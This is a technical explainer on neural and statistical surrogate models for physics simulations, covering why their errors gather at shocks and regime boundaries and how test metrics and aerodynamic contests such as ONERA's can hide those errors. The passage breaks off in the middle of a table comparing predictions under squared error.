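# Learned surrogate models for physics simulation: errors near sharp changes and how to detect them

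## What is a surrogate model, and what counts as a sharp change?

A surrogate model, also called an emulator or metamodel, is a fast model fitted to the inputs and outputs of a slower computer simulation and used in its place. Statisticians have built such models for decades, mostly to predict single numbers such as the drag of a wing. Neural networks have since extended them to whole fields, such as the pressure at every point on the wing's surface. A good surrogate runs in a fraction of a second and is often accurate on average, but its errors tend to be concentrated where the simulated result changes abruptly. Some of those places, such as a shock wave on a wing or the angle at which the wing loses lift, set the limits of a design.

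### What a simulation computes, and why designers run so many

A physics simulation solves the equations that govern a system for one shape and one set of conditions. For air flowing around a wing, the equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Nobody can solve them exactly for a real wing, so a program called a solver divides the surrounding space into a mesh of small cells and links the values in each cell to those in its neighbours. For a steady flow, the solver starts from a rough guess and corrects it repeatedly until the residual, the mismatch left in the equations, falls below a set tolerance. Large simulations may need thousands of iterations across millions of unknowns (Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit, 2026, *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations*). The result is a set of fields that give the pressure, velocity and temperature in every cell, from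 which engineers calculate the lift, drag or heat load.

Computing time varies widely with the amount of detail. In *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries* (2026), which simulates much of the turbulence directly, one simulation of a stalled airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) takes about 250 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and one of fast flow around a sphere takes more than 3,000. Thin structures in the flow account for much of the computing time because they need very small cells. In solvers that march forward in time explicitly, small cells also force small time steps. Halving the cell width halves the longest stable step, or cuts it to a quarter where viscosity sets the limit.

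Each run gives the result for one case, and a design study needs many. An optimiser tests many shapes. A loads database, which records the forces on an aircraft throughout its operating range, needs a result for each combination of speed, angle and control setting. Uncertainty studies repeat the calculation with slightly altered inputs to see how much the result changes. Trying just five values of each of five inputs takes 3,125 runs, which at 250 hours each would occupy a hundred graphics processors for most of a year. Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, estimate that each of these kinds of study may need tens to thousands of solutions. Their surrogate evaluated 1,001 candidate vehicle shapes in about three minutes on a single ordinary processor.

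### How engineers build a surrogate

To build a surrogate, engineers first decide which inputs to vary, over what ranges, and which combinations to simulate, since they can run only a limited number of simulations. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, name Latin hypercube sampling as a common method for choosing the combinations. For 100 runs, it divides the range of each input into 100 equal slices and places the runs so that each slice of each input contains exactly one. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, includes a surrogate built from 3,570 simulations of 401 aircraft shapes under up to ten flight conditions each, with both shapes and conditions chosen by Latin hypercube sampling.

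The reference solver is the trusted, though not necessarily exact, simulation whose results the surrogate learns from and is later compared with. Many industrial solvers average out the turbulence and approximate its effects with formulas. According to *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries*, common versions predict the onset of stall about 2° too late or miss it entirely. A surrogate that copied such a solver perfectly would copy this mistake too. The surrogate's own error is only the difference between its prediction and the reference solver's result.

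Fitting then adjusts the surrogate's internal parameters until its outputs closely match the training results, usually by minimising the average squared error or maximising the likelihood of the data. The amount of data varies widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) uses 17,386 simulations of 1,420 airfoils. Shukla and colleagues had 37 vehicle shapes in two groups and modelled each group separately, so each model trained on 19 or 16 shapes.

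Engineers test the fit on held-out cases, which are complete simulations kept out of training and used only for testing. They must be complete because neighbouring cells of one field hold nearly the same values, so a network trained on half the cells of a flow could fill in the other half without having learned how the flow responds to a new shape. Shukla and colleagues also excluded each held-out shape from the step that rescales the data, so that no information about it could reach the model. *AeroZoo* (2026), a set of test problems in aerodynamics, holds out entire shapes and entire ranges of the Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly a flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity.

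Once the surrogate passes, it replaces the solver inside the optimiser or the uncertainty study. Its accuracy may still drop there when it extrapolates beyond its training data, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

### Gaussian processes, neural operators and point-by-point networks

A Gaussian process is a statistical surrogate that starts from an assumption about similarity: nearby inputs give correlated outputs, and the correlation fades with distance. A common choice for the covariance between the outputs at inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

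$$c(x,x') = \theta_0 \exp\left(-\vartheta \lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ sets how much the output varies overall and $\vartheta$ how quickly the correlation decays. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the known results, with weights that follow from these covariances, and the same calculation yields a variance. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, which suits the method to hundreds or a few thousand of them. Liu, Shen and Li (2026), in *Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations*, fitted one to 1,000 simulated fusion designs in about 15 minutes. It then predicted a new design in 14 milliseconds, against some 7 seconds for a single run of their solver, which is itself a cheap one-dimensional code.

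A neural operator is a neural network that maps an input function, such as an initial state, to an output function, such as a later flow field. The input can also be a handful of design parameters. In the type known as DeepONet, the predicted field at position $x$ for input $\xi$ is

$$\hat q(x;\xi) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} b_j(\xi)\,\phi_j(x).$$

One part of the network, the trunk, supplies $r$ spatial patterns $\phi_j$ that every prediction shares, and another part, the branch, uses the input to set how much of each pattern to mix in. Because the output is a whole field, engineers can compute drag, heating or any other quantity from it without training a new model for each.

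Networks that predict a field point by point, often called neural fields, take a position as one of their inputs and return the values there. The network of Zafar and colleagues receives a cell's coordinates, the distance and direction to the nearest wall, and the flight conditions, and returns the cell's velocity, pressure, temperature and turbulence variables. It also pools information across the mesh. A neural field can train on a sample of the points and then predict the values at all of them. *Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* (2025) does this for a standard airliner shape, using 149 simulations and a surface of 454,404 points. The distinction between neural fields and neural operators is not strict, since the trunk of a DeepONet is also a network that takes a position as input.

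### Sharp features and regime boundaries

A sharp feature is a thin region of a predicted field where the value changes abruptly. The standard example is a shock wave. On an airliner near cruising speed, air accelerates past the speed of sound over the top of the wing, then slows back below it through a shock, where the pressure rises over a very short distance. In *Transonic Buffet Modeling via Invariant Manifolds* (2026), the pressure along the top of an airfoil at Mach 0.71, or 71% of the speed of sound, stays nearly flat up to the shock and then climbs steeply. Changes across a shock can be much larger at higher speeds. For an idealised gas arriving at Mach 10, Shukla and colleagues calculate that the temperature behind a head-on shock is 20.4 times the temperature in front. Other sharp features include flame fronts and boundary layers, the thin layers in which moving air slows to rest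 against a surface.

How sharp a feature looks depends on the scale. A shock in dense air is on the order of a thousandth of a millimetre thick, but a simulation of a whole wing spreads it over a few grid cells, each much wider than the shock. Some features also have internal structure. A shock strong enough to break up air molecules has a thicker zone behind it where chemical reactions move the gas towards equilibrium, and temperature and composition change over different distances in that zone.

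A regime boundary is the set of inputs at which the simulated system switches abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another. Stall is a familiar example. As a wing's angle of attack (its tilt relative to the oncoming air) increases, its lift at first grows almost in proportion. Past a critical angle, the air separates from the upper surface, lift drops and drag climbs. For the airfoil in *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries*, the flow is still mostly attached at 10°, but at 12° it has separated over a wide region and does not reattach.

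Flow past a sphere also has a regime boundary. As the Reynolds number approaches about 500,000, the air stays attached to the surface well past the sphere's widest point instead of separating just before it. The wake narrows, and in experiments the drag coefficient (drag adjusted for speed and size) falls to around 20% of its earlier value.

Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, put the general situation in mathematical form. The output is a patchwork,

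$$f(x) = f_k(x) \quad \text{for } x \in X_k,$$

with a separate function $f_k$ on each region $X_k$ of the input space. In practice neither the number of regions nor their borders are known in advance. With two inputs a border is a curve, and with ten it is a nine-dimensional surface that a few hundred simulations can only sample thinly.

Designers shape certain thick wind turbine airfoils to stall gradually, so that the lift curve flattens out instead of breaking, as Griffin, Lee and colleagues note in *Predicting the onset of airfoil stall in transitional and turbulent flows* (2026). Whether a transition is sharp for a surrogate depends on its width compared with the spacing of the training runs. If the runs are 4° apart, a stall that takes 2° can fall entirely between two of them, while one that takes 10° will include at least two runs.

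### How a moving shock connects them

Suppose that an airfoil flying at Mach 0.80 has a shock halfway along its upper surface, and that at Mach 0.81 the shock sits at 54% of the way. Consider a pressure sensor at 52%. At the lower speed the sensor is behind the shock and reads a high pressure. At the higher speed the shock has moved past it, and the reading falls sharply, although the pressure curve as a whole has hardly changed its shape. A simple formula captures this. If $s(M)$ is the position of the shock at Mach number $M$, then

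$$p(x,M) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{front}} & \text{if } x < s(M), \\ p_{\text{behind}} & \text{if } x > s(M). \end{cases}$$

At a fixed speed, the pressure along the wing jumps at $x = s(M)$, which is a sharp feature. The pressure at a fixed position $x$ also jumps as the speed varies, at the speed for which $s(M) = x$. Welper (2017), in *h and hp-adaptive Interpolation by Transformed Snapshots*, draws both jumps as a single line in a plane with position on one axis and the input on the other. A surrogate that predicts pressure at a given point therefore has to reproduce an abrupt response to its input, even where the flow stays in the same regime.

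Real shocks do move in this way. In the wind-tunnel measurements of *Mach and Reynolds Number Effects on Transonic Buffet* (2022), the shock on an airliner wing moves back and then forward as the angle of attack increases, so it can cross the same point twice.

Total lift changes only slightly when the shock moves slightly. Lift adds up the pressure over the whole surface, and in the formula above a shift of the shock by a distance $\Delta s$ changes that sum by $(p_{\text{front}} - p_{\text{behind}})\,\Delta s$. So the same change in speed can be abrupt for a surrogate that predicts local pressure and smooth for one that predicts lift. Stall is different because the lift itself drops. Shukla and colleagues saw the difference between local and total quantities when modelling a hypersonic vehicle at 29 angles of attack. Heating and forces on its surface varied smoothly with the angle, and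 their surrogate for these needed no special treatment. Their surrogate for the density of the surrounding air, where the shock moved with the angle, did need special treatment.

Welper distinguishes the movement of shocks, which occurs at every value of the input, from changes in their pattern, which happen only at particular values, when a shock forms or two collide. A change of pattern can mark a regime boundary. In *Discontinuity-aware KAN-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025), an airfoil at Mach 0.7 has no shock at an angle of attack of 0° but has one at 4°. In *Deep learning-based predictive modelling of transonic flow over an aerofoil* (2024), the flow passes through three regimes as speed increases. At Mach 0.75, the unsteadiness comes mainly from vortices shed by the airfoil. From about Mach 0.8, strong shocks move back and forth along the upper and lower sides in alternation,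 and lift and drag oscillate with them. Above Mach 0.89, the shocks stop moving.

### Where sharp changes matter

In aerodynamics, Adjetey and She motivate their method with studies of a reusable NASA booster, which found that slight changes in re-entry speed or angle could sharply alter its lift. In combustion, a thin flame front separates burnt gas from unburnt, and a slight increase in temperature may ignite a mixture. In contact and collision, the force between two bodies is zero until they touch, and a small change in aim can turn a hit into a miss. In fusion implosions, which crush a capsule of fuel until it burns, *Fusion alpha particle momentum deposition in thermonuclear burn dynamics* (2025) describes an "ignition cliff" on which changing the speed needed for ignition by a few tens of kilometres per second would alter the energy released by a large factor.

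## What does a good score on held-out simulations show?

Engineers judge a surrogate mainly by how well it predicts held-out cases. The usual scores add up the errors over every cell of every test field, so errors at a shock that occupies a small share of the cells contribute little. A surrogate can miss a shock and still explain more than 95% of the variance in the test results. Scores based on the worst-case error, the error in a particular region or how well the surrogate ranks competing designs are more informative, but which surrogate is best sometimes depends on the score used.

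### Splitting the simulations

The simplest way to test a surrogate is to set some simulations aside before training, often about 20% of them. Developers of neural networks usually set aside a second group, the validation set, to choose settings such as the number of layers and to decide when to stop training. Because they keep the settings that do best on the validation set, the score on those cases is too favourable. Only cases that influenced none of these choices give a fair score.

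Setting runs aside for testing is wasteful when each one takes hours or days. In k-fold cross-validation, engineers divide the runs into k groups and train k surrogates, each on all but one group. They test each surrogate on the group left out, so every run is used for testing once. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case where each group is a single run. Shukla and colleagues used it for their 37 vehicle shapes because a separate test set of eight would have taken up more than a fifth of their data.

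Cross-validation scores a set of slightly different surrogates, each trained on less data than the final one, and the result can be far from the final surrogate's true score. Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Model predictivity assessment* by fitting Gaussian processes to simple formulas, for which they could compute the true score from a million points. When the training inputs are spread evenly, removing one leaves a gap exactly where the surrogate must then predict, so leave-one-out cross-validation overstates the error. For one formula with two inputs, a surrogate trained on 15 runs explained between 80% and 90% of the variance, but the leave-one-out estimate was below 30%.

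When engineers can run new simulations for testing, randomly chosen points may land close to training runs, where prediction is easy, or leave large areas untested. Iooss, Boussouf and colleagues (2010), in *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes*, therefore place test points away from the training runs. Errors tend to be largest in those gaps, so a plain average over such points overstates the surrogate's overall error. Fekhari and colleagues correct for this by weighting each test error according to how far the point lies from the training runs, and in most of their trials the weighted score came closer to the true one.

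The score also depends on luck. Fekhari and colleagues had 1,000 simulations of a reactor losing its cooling water, each giving the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. They split these runs at random into training and test sets, 1,000 times for each of several proportions. When the test set held 10% to 30% of the runs (20% is customary), the scores fell into two clusters, and the lower one came from unlucky choices of test cases. With test sets of 30% to 70%, there was a single cluster. The choice of training runs matters too. For one formula with about 30 training runs, Iooss and colleagues obtained scores around 0.9 that varied by about 0.2 between ordinary Latin hypercubes. Hypercubes that they had optimised for even coverage scored about 0.95 and varied by 0.05.

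Holding out complete simulations, rather than points within them, is sometimes not enough. Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026) built *Ground-Wing*, a set of 770 simulations of 194 race-car front wings, most of them at four heights above the road. The heights are only 15 mm apart, so a random split of the simulations would leave near-copies of many test cases in the training set. They therefore kept all the simulations of each wing on the same side of the split. For an aircraft whose shape is already fixed, holding out flight conditions is the more relevant test, because the surrogate will be used only for new conditions.

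### R², relative error and maximum error

Let $y_i$ be the reference solver's value in cell $i$, $\hat y_i$ the surrogate's prediction, and $\bar y$ the mean of the reference values. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}, \qquad E_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}}, \qquad E_{\max} = \max_i |y_i-\hat y_i|.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance that the surrogate explains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than predicting the mean everywhere, and negative for anything worse. Many statisticians write it $Q^2$ when they compute it on test cases. $E_2$ is the relative L2 error, the L2 norm of the errors divided by that of the field, and $E_{\max}$ is the maximum error. When the output is a single number such as drag, the sums run over test simulations instead of cells. For fields, some studies pool the cells of all the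 test simulations into one sum.

A worst-case error per simulation starts from one error for each test simulation and keeps the largest. With the relative mean absolute error, it is

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \max_f \frac{\sum_i |y_i^f-\hat y_i^f|}{\sum_i |y_i^f|},$$

where $f$ numbers the test simulations.

Suppose a field has 1,000 cells, with the value 1 in the first 500 and 0 in the rest, and a surrogate places the step 5 cells from its true position. The prediction is wrong by 1 in each of those 5 cells and exact everywhere else, so the squared errors add up to 5. The squared differences between the reference values and their mean of 0.5 add up to 250, and the squared reference values add up to 500. Therefore $R^2 = 1 - 5/250 = 0.98$ and $E_2 = \sqrt{5/500} = 10\%$, although the error in the 5 cells is the full height of the step. The table compares this prediction with two others.

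| Prediction | R² | Relative L2 error | Relative mean absolute error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 cells out of place | 0.98 | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Error of 0.071 in every cell | 0.98 | 10% | 14% | 0.071 |
| Step 1 cell out of place | 0.996 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 1 |

The first two predictions have the same R² and relative L2 error, although one is slightly wrong everywhere and the other is completely wrong in a few places. The maximum error distinguishes them, but it is the same whether a step is misplaced by 1 cell or by 50. For a shock, the distance by which the surrogate misplaces it is often more useful than any of these metrics.

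The relative L2 error also depends on where the field's zero is set. Adding 10 to every value in the field, as might happen when an engineer measures pressure from vacuum instead of from the surrounding air, lowers the relative L2 error of the first prediction from 10% to 0.7% and leaves its R² unchanged. Two studies' percentages are therefore comparable only if both measured the field from the same zero. The worst-case error per simulation is still an average over the cells of one simulation, so a surrogate that put the step 5 cells out of place in every test case would have a worst-case error of 1%.

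### The ONERA aircraft challenge

In May 2025 ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, launched a public contest that scored surrogates on their average and worst performance. *ONERA's CRM WBPN database for machine learning activities* (Peter, Bennehard and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which come from 468 simulations of a standard airliner shape with its fuselage, wing and engine housings. The simulations cover 13 Mach numbers from 0.30 to 0.96, with 12 angles of attack at each, and three air pressures, which change the Reynolds number. Each simulation gives the pressure and three components of friction at 260,774 points on the surface. Contestants received 312 simulations and had to predict the other 156.

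The contest was largely a test of interpolation, because the organisers drew the hidden test set by taking 4 of the 12 angles at each of the 39 combinations of Mach number and pressure. The training set still held the other eight angles at the same speed and pressure as each test case. At three Mach numbers, the organisers also deliberately put the two most extreme angles in the training set to limit extrapolation. Their selection rule gives 156 test cases, which matches the number Peter and colleagues report. *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara, 2026), which describes the winning entry, gives 146, but adding the 312 training cases to that leaves the total ten short of 468.

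The score was

$$\text{score} = 5R^2 + 5\,(1-E_{\text{worst}}),$$

with a maximum of 10. Both parts are averages over the pressure and the three friction components. $R^2$ pools all points of all test cases, but cases at angles of 10° or more in either direction count only half, because the reference solver itself converges less reliably there. The worst-case part leaves those cases out and covers the remaining 140. Surrogates thus had little to lose from errors at the most extreme angles, where even a perfect match with the solver might differ from the flow over a real aircraft.

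The contest drew 64 participants and 75 submissions. Cenaero, the Belgian research centre where Salesses and colleagues work, won with a score of 8.81. ONERA's baseline came second with 8.64, followed by Air Liquide (8.48), the Spanish aerospace institute INTA (8.44) and a joint entry from CentraleSupélec and Transvalor (8.43). The baseline was the best of seven surrogates that Peter and colleagues had tested beforehand. The seven rank quite differently on the two parts of the score.

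| Surrogate | R² | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.973 | 21.0% |
| ONERA baseline: network predicting the whole surface at once | 0.956 | 22.8% |
| Interpolation on a learned low-dimensional map (IsoMap) | 0.940 | 29.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.938 | 32.5% |
| Network predicting point by point | 0.935 | 27.7% |
| Point-by-point network with separate branches for shape and flight condition | 0.935 | 30.0% |
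| Weighted average of the nearest training cases | 0.932 | 34.6% |
| Mixture of fixed surface patterns (proper orthogonal decomposition) | 0.890 | 29.2% |

Among the seven models ONERA compared, the mixture of fixed patterns had the lowest R² but the third-smallest worst-case error. The decision tree had the third-highest R² but only the sixth-smallest worst-case error. Even the best model's error on its worst cases was about a fifth of the average size of the quantity it was predicting.

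The baseline's most conspicuous mistake was not apparent from either number. At Mach 0.82 and an angle of 3°, the reference solver puts a shock on the upper surface of the wing. Peter and colleagues found no shock in the baseline's prediction, either in the pressure or in the friction along the direction of flight, although its R² for pressure over the whole test set was 0.972. For all seven surrogates, the worst-case pressure error occurred at Mach 0.3 and −6°, far below the speeds at which shocks form on a cruising airliner. The case with the missing shock therefore had a smaller average error than a case with no such shock.

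The winning entry averages the predictions of 20 neural fields. During its development, average and worst-case accuracy did not always improve together. When Salesses and colleagues enlarged their network, R² rose from 0.943 to 0.965 but the worst-case error stayed at 27.6%. For one of the friction components, the worst-case error rose from 39% to 47% even though R² improved from 0.931 to 0.960. They then trained the network to minimise the squared error relative to the true value instead of the plain squared error. This barely changed R², which reached 0.967, but cut the worst-case error to 25.1%. Finally, they divided the 312 simulations into five folds, trained eight networks for each, and kept the best 20 overall. This ensemble had a worst-case error of 21.0%, compared with 24.1% for an ensemble trained on a single split.

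Before that last step, their scores on the hidden cases had been persistently worse than on their own validation cases, mostly because of the worst-case part. Some gap is expected even for an equally good surrogate, because the largest error among 140 cases tends to exceed the largest among the 52 in their early validation set. The contest limited each participant to 20 submissions to prevent them from tuning a surrogate to the hidden cases by trial and error. But Salesses and colleagues found that their largest hidden-test errors came from fast flight at steep angles, such as Mach 0.85 at 8°, and adopted the five folds in response. The hidden set therefore influenced the final surrogate somewhat, and its score may be slightly better than it would be on fresh cases.

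The winner also did not beat the baseline on every quantity. Its worst-case error for pressure was 15.7%, against the baseline's 19.8%, and it was clearly ahead on one friction component but marginally behind on the other two. The winner's largest errors are mostly at shocks and in areas of separated flow. A later surrogate, FluidFlow, reached an R² of 0.965 on the same split, but its developers did not publish a worst-case error, so it has no score on the contest's scale.

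### Errors counted region by region

Scoring each region separately shows where an improvement comes from. In *Where the Error Lives*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a cubic box of fluid in which a sliding lid stirs the flow around solid objects. The velocity jumps where the lid meets the fixed walls it slides towards or away from, and in the exact equations the pressure there grows without limit. On a grid, this produces very large pressures in a few cells along those edges. They trained a surrogate network on a grid of 64 cells a side, transferred its predictions to a grid of 128, and then added a correction computed from simulations of the empty box. They tested the predictions with and without the correction on 60 cases with 12 new arrangements of objects, and finalized the predictions before running the reference simulations.

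The correction lowered the relative L2 error of the whole field from 20.6% to 7.5%, almost entirely by reducing the error at the edges of the lid. The error stayed at 6.9% in the interior of the box, away from the walls, and at 8.4% at the pressure peaks around the objects. The lid edges contain only 1.5% of the cells, but they account for 69% of the sum of squared deviations from the mean pressure and 95% of the original surrogate's squared error.

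The arithmetic follows from a formula that splits the overall error into regional ones:

$$E_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_R s_R\,E_R^2,$$

where $E_R$ is the relative L2 error in region $R$ and $s_R$ is that region's share of the pressure energy. For the original surrogate, the edges contribute about $0.69 \times 0.244^2 = 0.041$, and the interior contributes $0.13 \times 0.069^2 = 0.0006$. With these averages, a perfect prediction of the whole interior would lower the total error only from about 20.5% to 20.4%. A developer who chose between surrogates by total error would hardly notice such an improvement, even if the pressure on the objects were the reason for building the surrogate.

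Zhou and colleagues also scored the pressure field of the empty box as if it were a prediction for a box with objects in it. Its total error was 8.9%, less than half that of the original surrogate, but its error near the objects was 43.9%. They defined the edge region after seeing the test results, which would normally weaken the finding, but the pattern held for every width they tried, from 1 to 16 cells. The exact shares are specific to this flow and grid. For example, a lid whose speed falls smoothly to zero at its edges would produce much smaller pressures there.

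In other flows, the region that matters contributes too little to the overall error. Drag and heating depend on conditions at a vehicle's surface, but in the hypersonic simulations of Shukla and colleagues only 266,848 of about 50.8 million points lie on it, or about 1 in 190. If the values were of similar size everywhere, a surrogate that predicted zero at every surface point and was exact elsewhere would have a relative L2 error of only about 7%. Shukla and colleagues used separate surrogates for air density and for the surface, and the error of one could not have been inferred from the error of the other. The density surrogate had an error of 12.28% at a held-out angle, while the surface surrogate predicted the total heat load to within 0.22%.

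They give two further reasons why a small error in a field may not carry over to heating or friction. Heat flow into the surface depends on how steeply the temperature changes next to it,

$$q_w = -k\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial n},$$

where $k$ is the conductivity of the air and $n$ the distance from the surface. A ripple in the predicted temperature with half the wavelength but the same height leaves the L2 error unchanged and doubles the error in the slope. The other reason is that errors near the surface often have the same sign. If the surrogate makes the temperature profile too shallow everywhere, the mistakes add up in the total heat load instead of cancelling. In leave-one-out tests on their 37 shapes, Shukla and colleagues obtained errors of 1.16% in drag and 1.62% in the average heat flow, but 5.29% in its peak value.

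Comparing two averages gives a hint of where errors lie, even without dividing the field into regions. The relative L2 error exceeds the relative mean absolute error only if the errors are more unevenly spread than the field itself. In the example of the displaced step, the L2 error was ten times as large. Cenzato and colleagues tested six neural networks on their wings, and the L2 error was larger for all six, by 10% to 32% for pressure and 26% to 62% for friction. On one wing whose error maps they examined closely, most of the networks had their largest pressure errors in the band of strong suction on the underside, where the pressure changes most steeply.

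### Forces, rankings and combined scores

Designers often need only a force, or only to know which of two shapes is better, so some tests score those directly. The displaced step changes the sum over the field by 5 in 500, or 1%, and a second step displaced in the opposite direction could cancel that change. A predicted force may therefore be accurate even when the field has local errors. Cenzato and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it. Their six networks ranked almost the same by force error as by field error, from AB-UPT, with an average lift error of 0.85% and a pressure error of 2.6%, to X-MeshGraphNet, with 8.9% and 27%.

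They also computed two versions of R² for the forces. One measures how closely a plot of predicted against true values fits the best-fitting straight line, and the other how closely it fits the line where the two are equal. For lift, X-MeshGraphNet scored 0.961 on the first and 0.898 on the second, so its predictions tracked the trend but were systematically off. Such a bias does little harm when choosing between designs but matters much more when checking whether a design meets a required value.

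Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, describe a contest that combined field errors, force errors, ranking and speed into one score. About 240 teams entered. Their surrogates learned from 103 airfoil simulations and predicted 200 similar cases and 496 at Reynolds numbers outside the training range. Field accuracy and speed on the similar cases made up 40% of the score, and lift and drag another 30%. For each force, the organisers measured the average relative error and the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a surrogate ranks all the test airfoils correctly by that force. The remaining 30% came from the same measurements on the cases outside the training range. Each accuracy and force measure earned 0, 1 or 2 points based on two fixed thresholds.

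The winner scored 84.68 without using a neural network. It reshapes every airfoil's mesh to a common form, compresses the fields into a few numbers and predicts those with Gaussian processes. OpenFOAM, the solver that produced the reference data, scored 82.5. It matches its own results exactly, so it can only have lost points for speed, which counted for a quarter of both the 40% and the final 30%, or 17.5 points in all. The winner was about 160 times faster than the solver and lost fewer points through its errors than it gained from speed. The organisers' baseline, a simple neural network, was 750 times faster than the solver but scored 11.09. These totals depend on how the organisers weighted speed against accuracy, and a designer with other priorities could reasonably rank the entries differently. A ranking by test error also does not carry over to every use. When researchers placed surrogates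 inside a running solver, the ranking did not match the order in which the surrogates failed.

A designer who improves a shape step by step needs the surrogate to predict correctly whether each change raises or lowers a quantity such as lift. Cenzato and colleagues took every pair of simulations in their test set and compared the predicted change in lift with the true one. AB-UPT had the right sign for 99.0% of the pairs and X-MeshGraphNet for 91.5%, but AB-UPT predicted the size of the change to within 10% for 81.8% of the pairs and X-MeshGraphNet for only 25.8%. Many pairs are wings with very different lift, whose order is easy to predict, so both surrogates would probably do worse on the small changes near the end of an optimisation. Both also had larger force errors on wings unlike those in their training set. Cenzato and colleagues had also limited the wings' angles to a range in which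 none of them stalls, and had chosen heights above the road at which the air beneath would not separate and make the downforce collapse, so these results come from designs whose lift changes smoothly.

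## Why do errors gather at shocks and other steep features of a predicted field?

A surrogate learns from a limited number of simulations, and a shock usually sits in a slightly different place in each. Many surrogates predict a new case by mixing the known fields, which turns one sharp step into several smaller ones. Training on squared error also smears the front wherever the shock's position is uncertain from the data. Neural networks tend to reproduce fine detail less accurately than broad trends, and a model that adds up a fixed set of patterns may need hundreds or thousands of them to represent a moving shock accurately. Newer designs that track the shock's position reduce these errors, but recent surrogates still misplace shocks on aircraft wings.

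Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, mapped their surrogates' errors cell by cell. For a chemical reaction that spreads in waves, the errors were mainly along the moving reaction front. For a gas that starts with different densities and velocities in four quadrants, they were along the boundaries between the quadrants and stayed small in the interiors. A steep feature can cause errors even when it hardly moves. Shukla and colleagues predicted the surface pressure on the blunt nose of one of their simulated vehicles with a relative L2 error of 2.85%, and nearly all of that error came from the small area around the point where the air comes to rest.

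### Blending neighbouring cases

Take a field along a line from $x=0$ to $x=1$ that equals 1 up to a step at $x=s$ and 0 beyond it. The input of the simulation sets the position $s$. The training set holds two simulations, with steps at 0.4 and 0.6, and the surrogate has to predict the case with the step at 0.5. If it interpolates linearly between the two known fields, it returns their average:

$$\hat y(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x < 0.4, \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.4 < x < 0.6, \\ 0 & \text{if } x > 0.6. \end{cases}$$

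The true field has one full step at 0.5. The prediction has two steps of half the height, and it is wrong by 0.5 across a width of 0.2. The squared error adds up to $0.5^2 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, which gives a relative L2 error of 32% and an R² of 0.80. The total over the line is still exact, because the prediction is too low on one side of 0.5 and equally too high on the other. If the field were the pressure on a wing, the predicted lift would be correct despite the errors in pressure.

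More simulations help only slowly. If the training steps are a distance $h$ apart, the L2 error halfway between two of them is

$$\lVert \hat y - y \rVert_2 = \sqrt{0.5^2\,h} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{h}.$$

Because the error scales with the square root of the spacing, halving it requires a quarter of the spacing and therefore four times as many simulations. Reducing the relative error from 32% to 1% takes a thousand times as many. If two inputs both move the step and the simulations form a regular grid, halving the error takes sixteen times as many. The maximum error in the step example stays at 0.5 however close the simulations are. For a field that varies smoothly with the input, the error of linear interpolation falls with the square of the spacing, so halving it takes only about 1.4 times as many simulations.

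The square-root law holds for a perfectly sharp step. A simulated shock spreads over a few cells, and the error falls faster than the law predicts once the shock moves by less than its own width between neighbouring runs. For the airfoil described earlier, whose shock moves by 4% of the wing's width when the Mach number rises by 0.01, the runs would have to be much less than 0.01 apart in Mach number.

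Several common surrogates blend in this way. When engineers fit a Gaussian process to every cell with the same correlation settings, the prediction weights depend only on the inputs, so every cell uses the same weights and the predicted field is a weighted sum of the training fields. A weighted average of the nearest training cases also blends their fields, and it had the largest worst-case error of all the surrogates in the ONERA challenge. A mixture of fixed surface patterns blends the training fields too, if the amount of each pattern comes from linear interpolation between training cases.

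Blending is avoidable in principle. A surrogate that averages the two positions instead of the two fields gets 0.5, draws a step there and makes no error. A neural network that receives both $x$ and $s$ can do this with a single unit, since

$$\hat y(x;s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-x)/\delta}}$$

is a step of width about $\delta$ that sits wherever $s$ puts it. But a network trained on two simulations can match both of them perfectly and still blend in between, because nothing in the data rules that out.

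### What squared error rewards

Most surrogates train by minimising the average squared error, and the best prediction under that measure is an average. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) gives the derivation. For an uncertain outcome $Y$ and a single predicted value $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-a)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \left(\mathbb{E}[Y]-a\right)^2.$$

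The first term does not depend on the prediction, so the expected error is smallest when $a$ equals the mean of $Y$.

Suppose the training data narrow the position of a step to between 0.4 and 0.6, with every position equally likely. At a point $x$ in that interval, the true value is 1 if the step lies beyond $x$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the probability that the step lies beyond $x$, which falls linearly from 1 at $x=0.4$ to 0 at $x=0.6$. The best prediction is therefore a ramp, although none of the possible fields contains one. The table compares the ramp with two sharp predictions.

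| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
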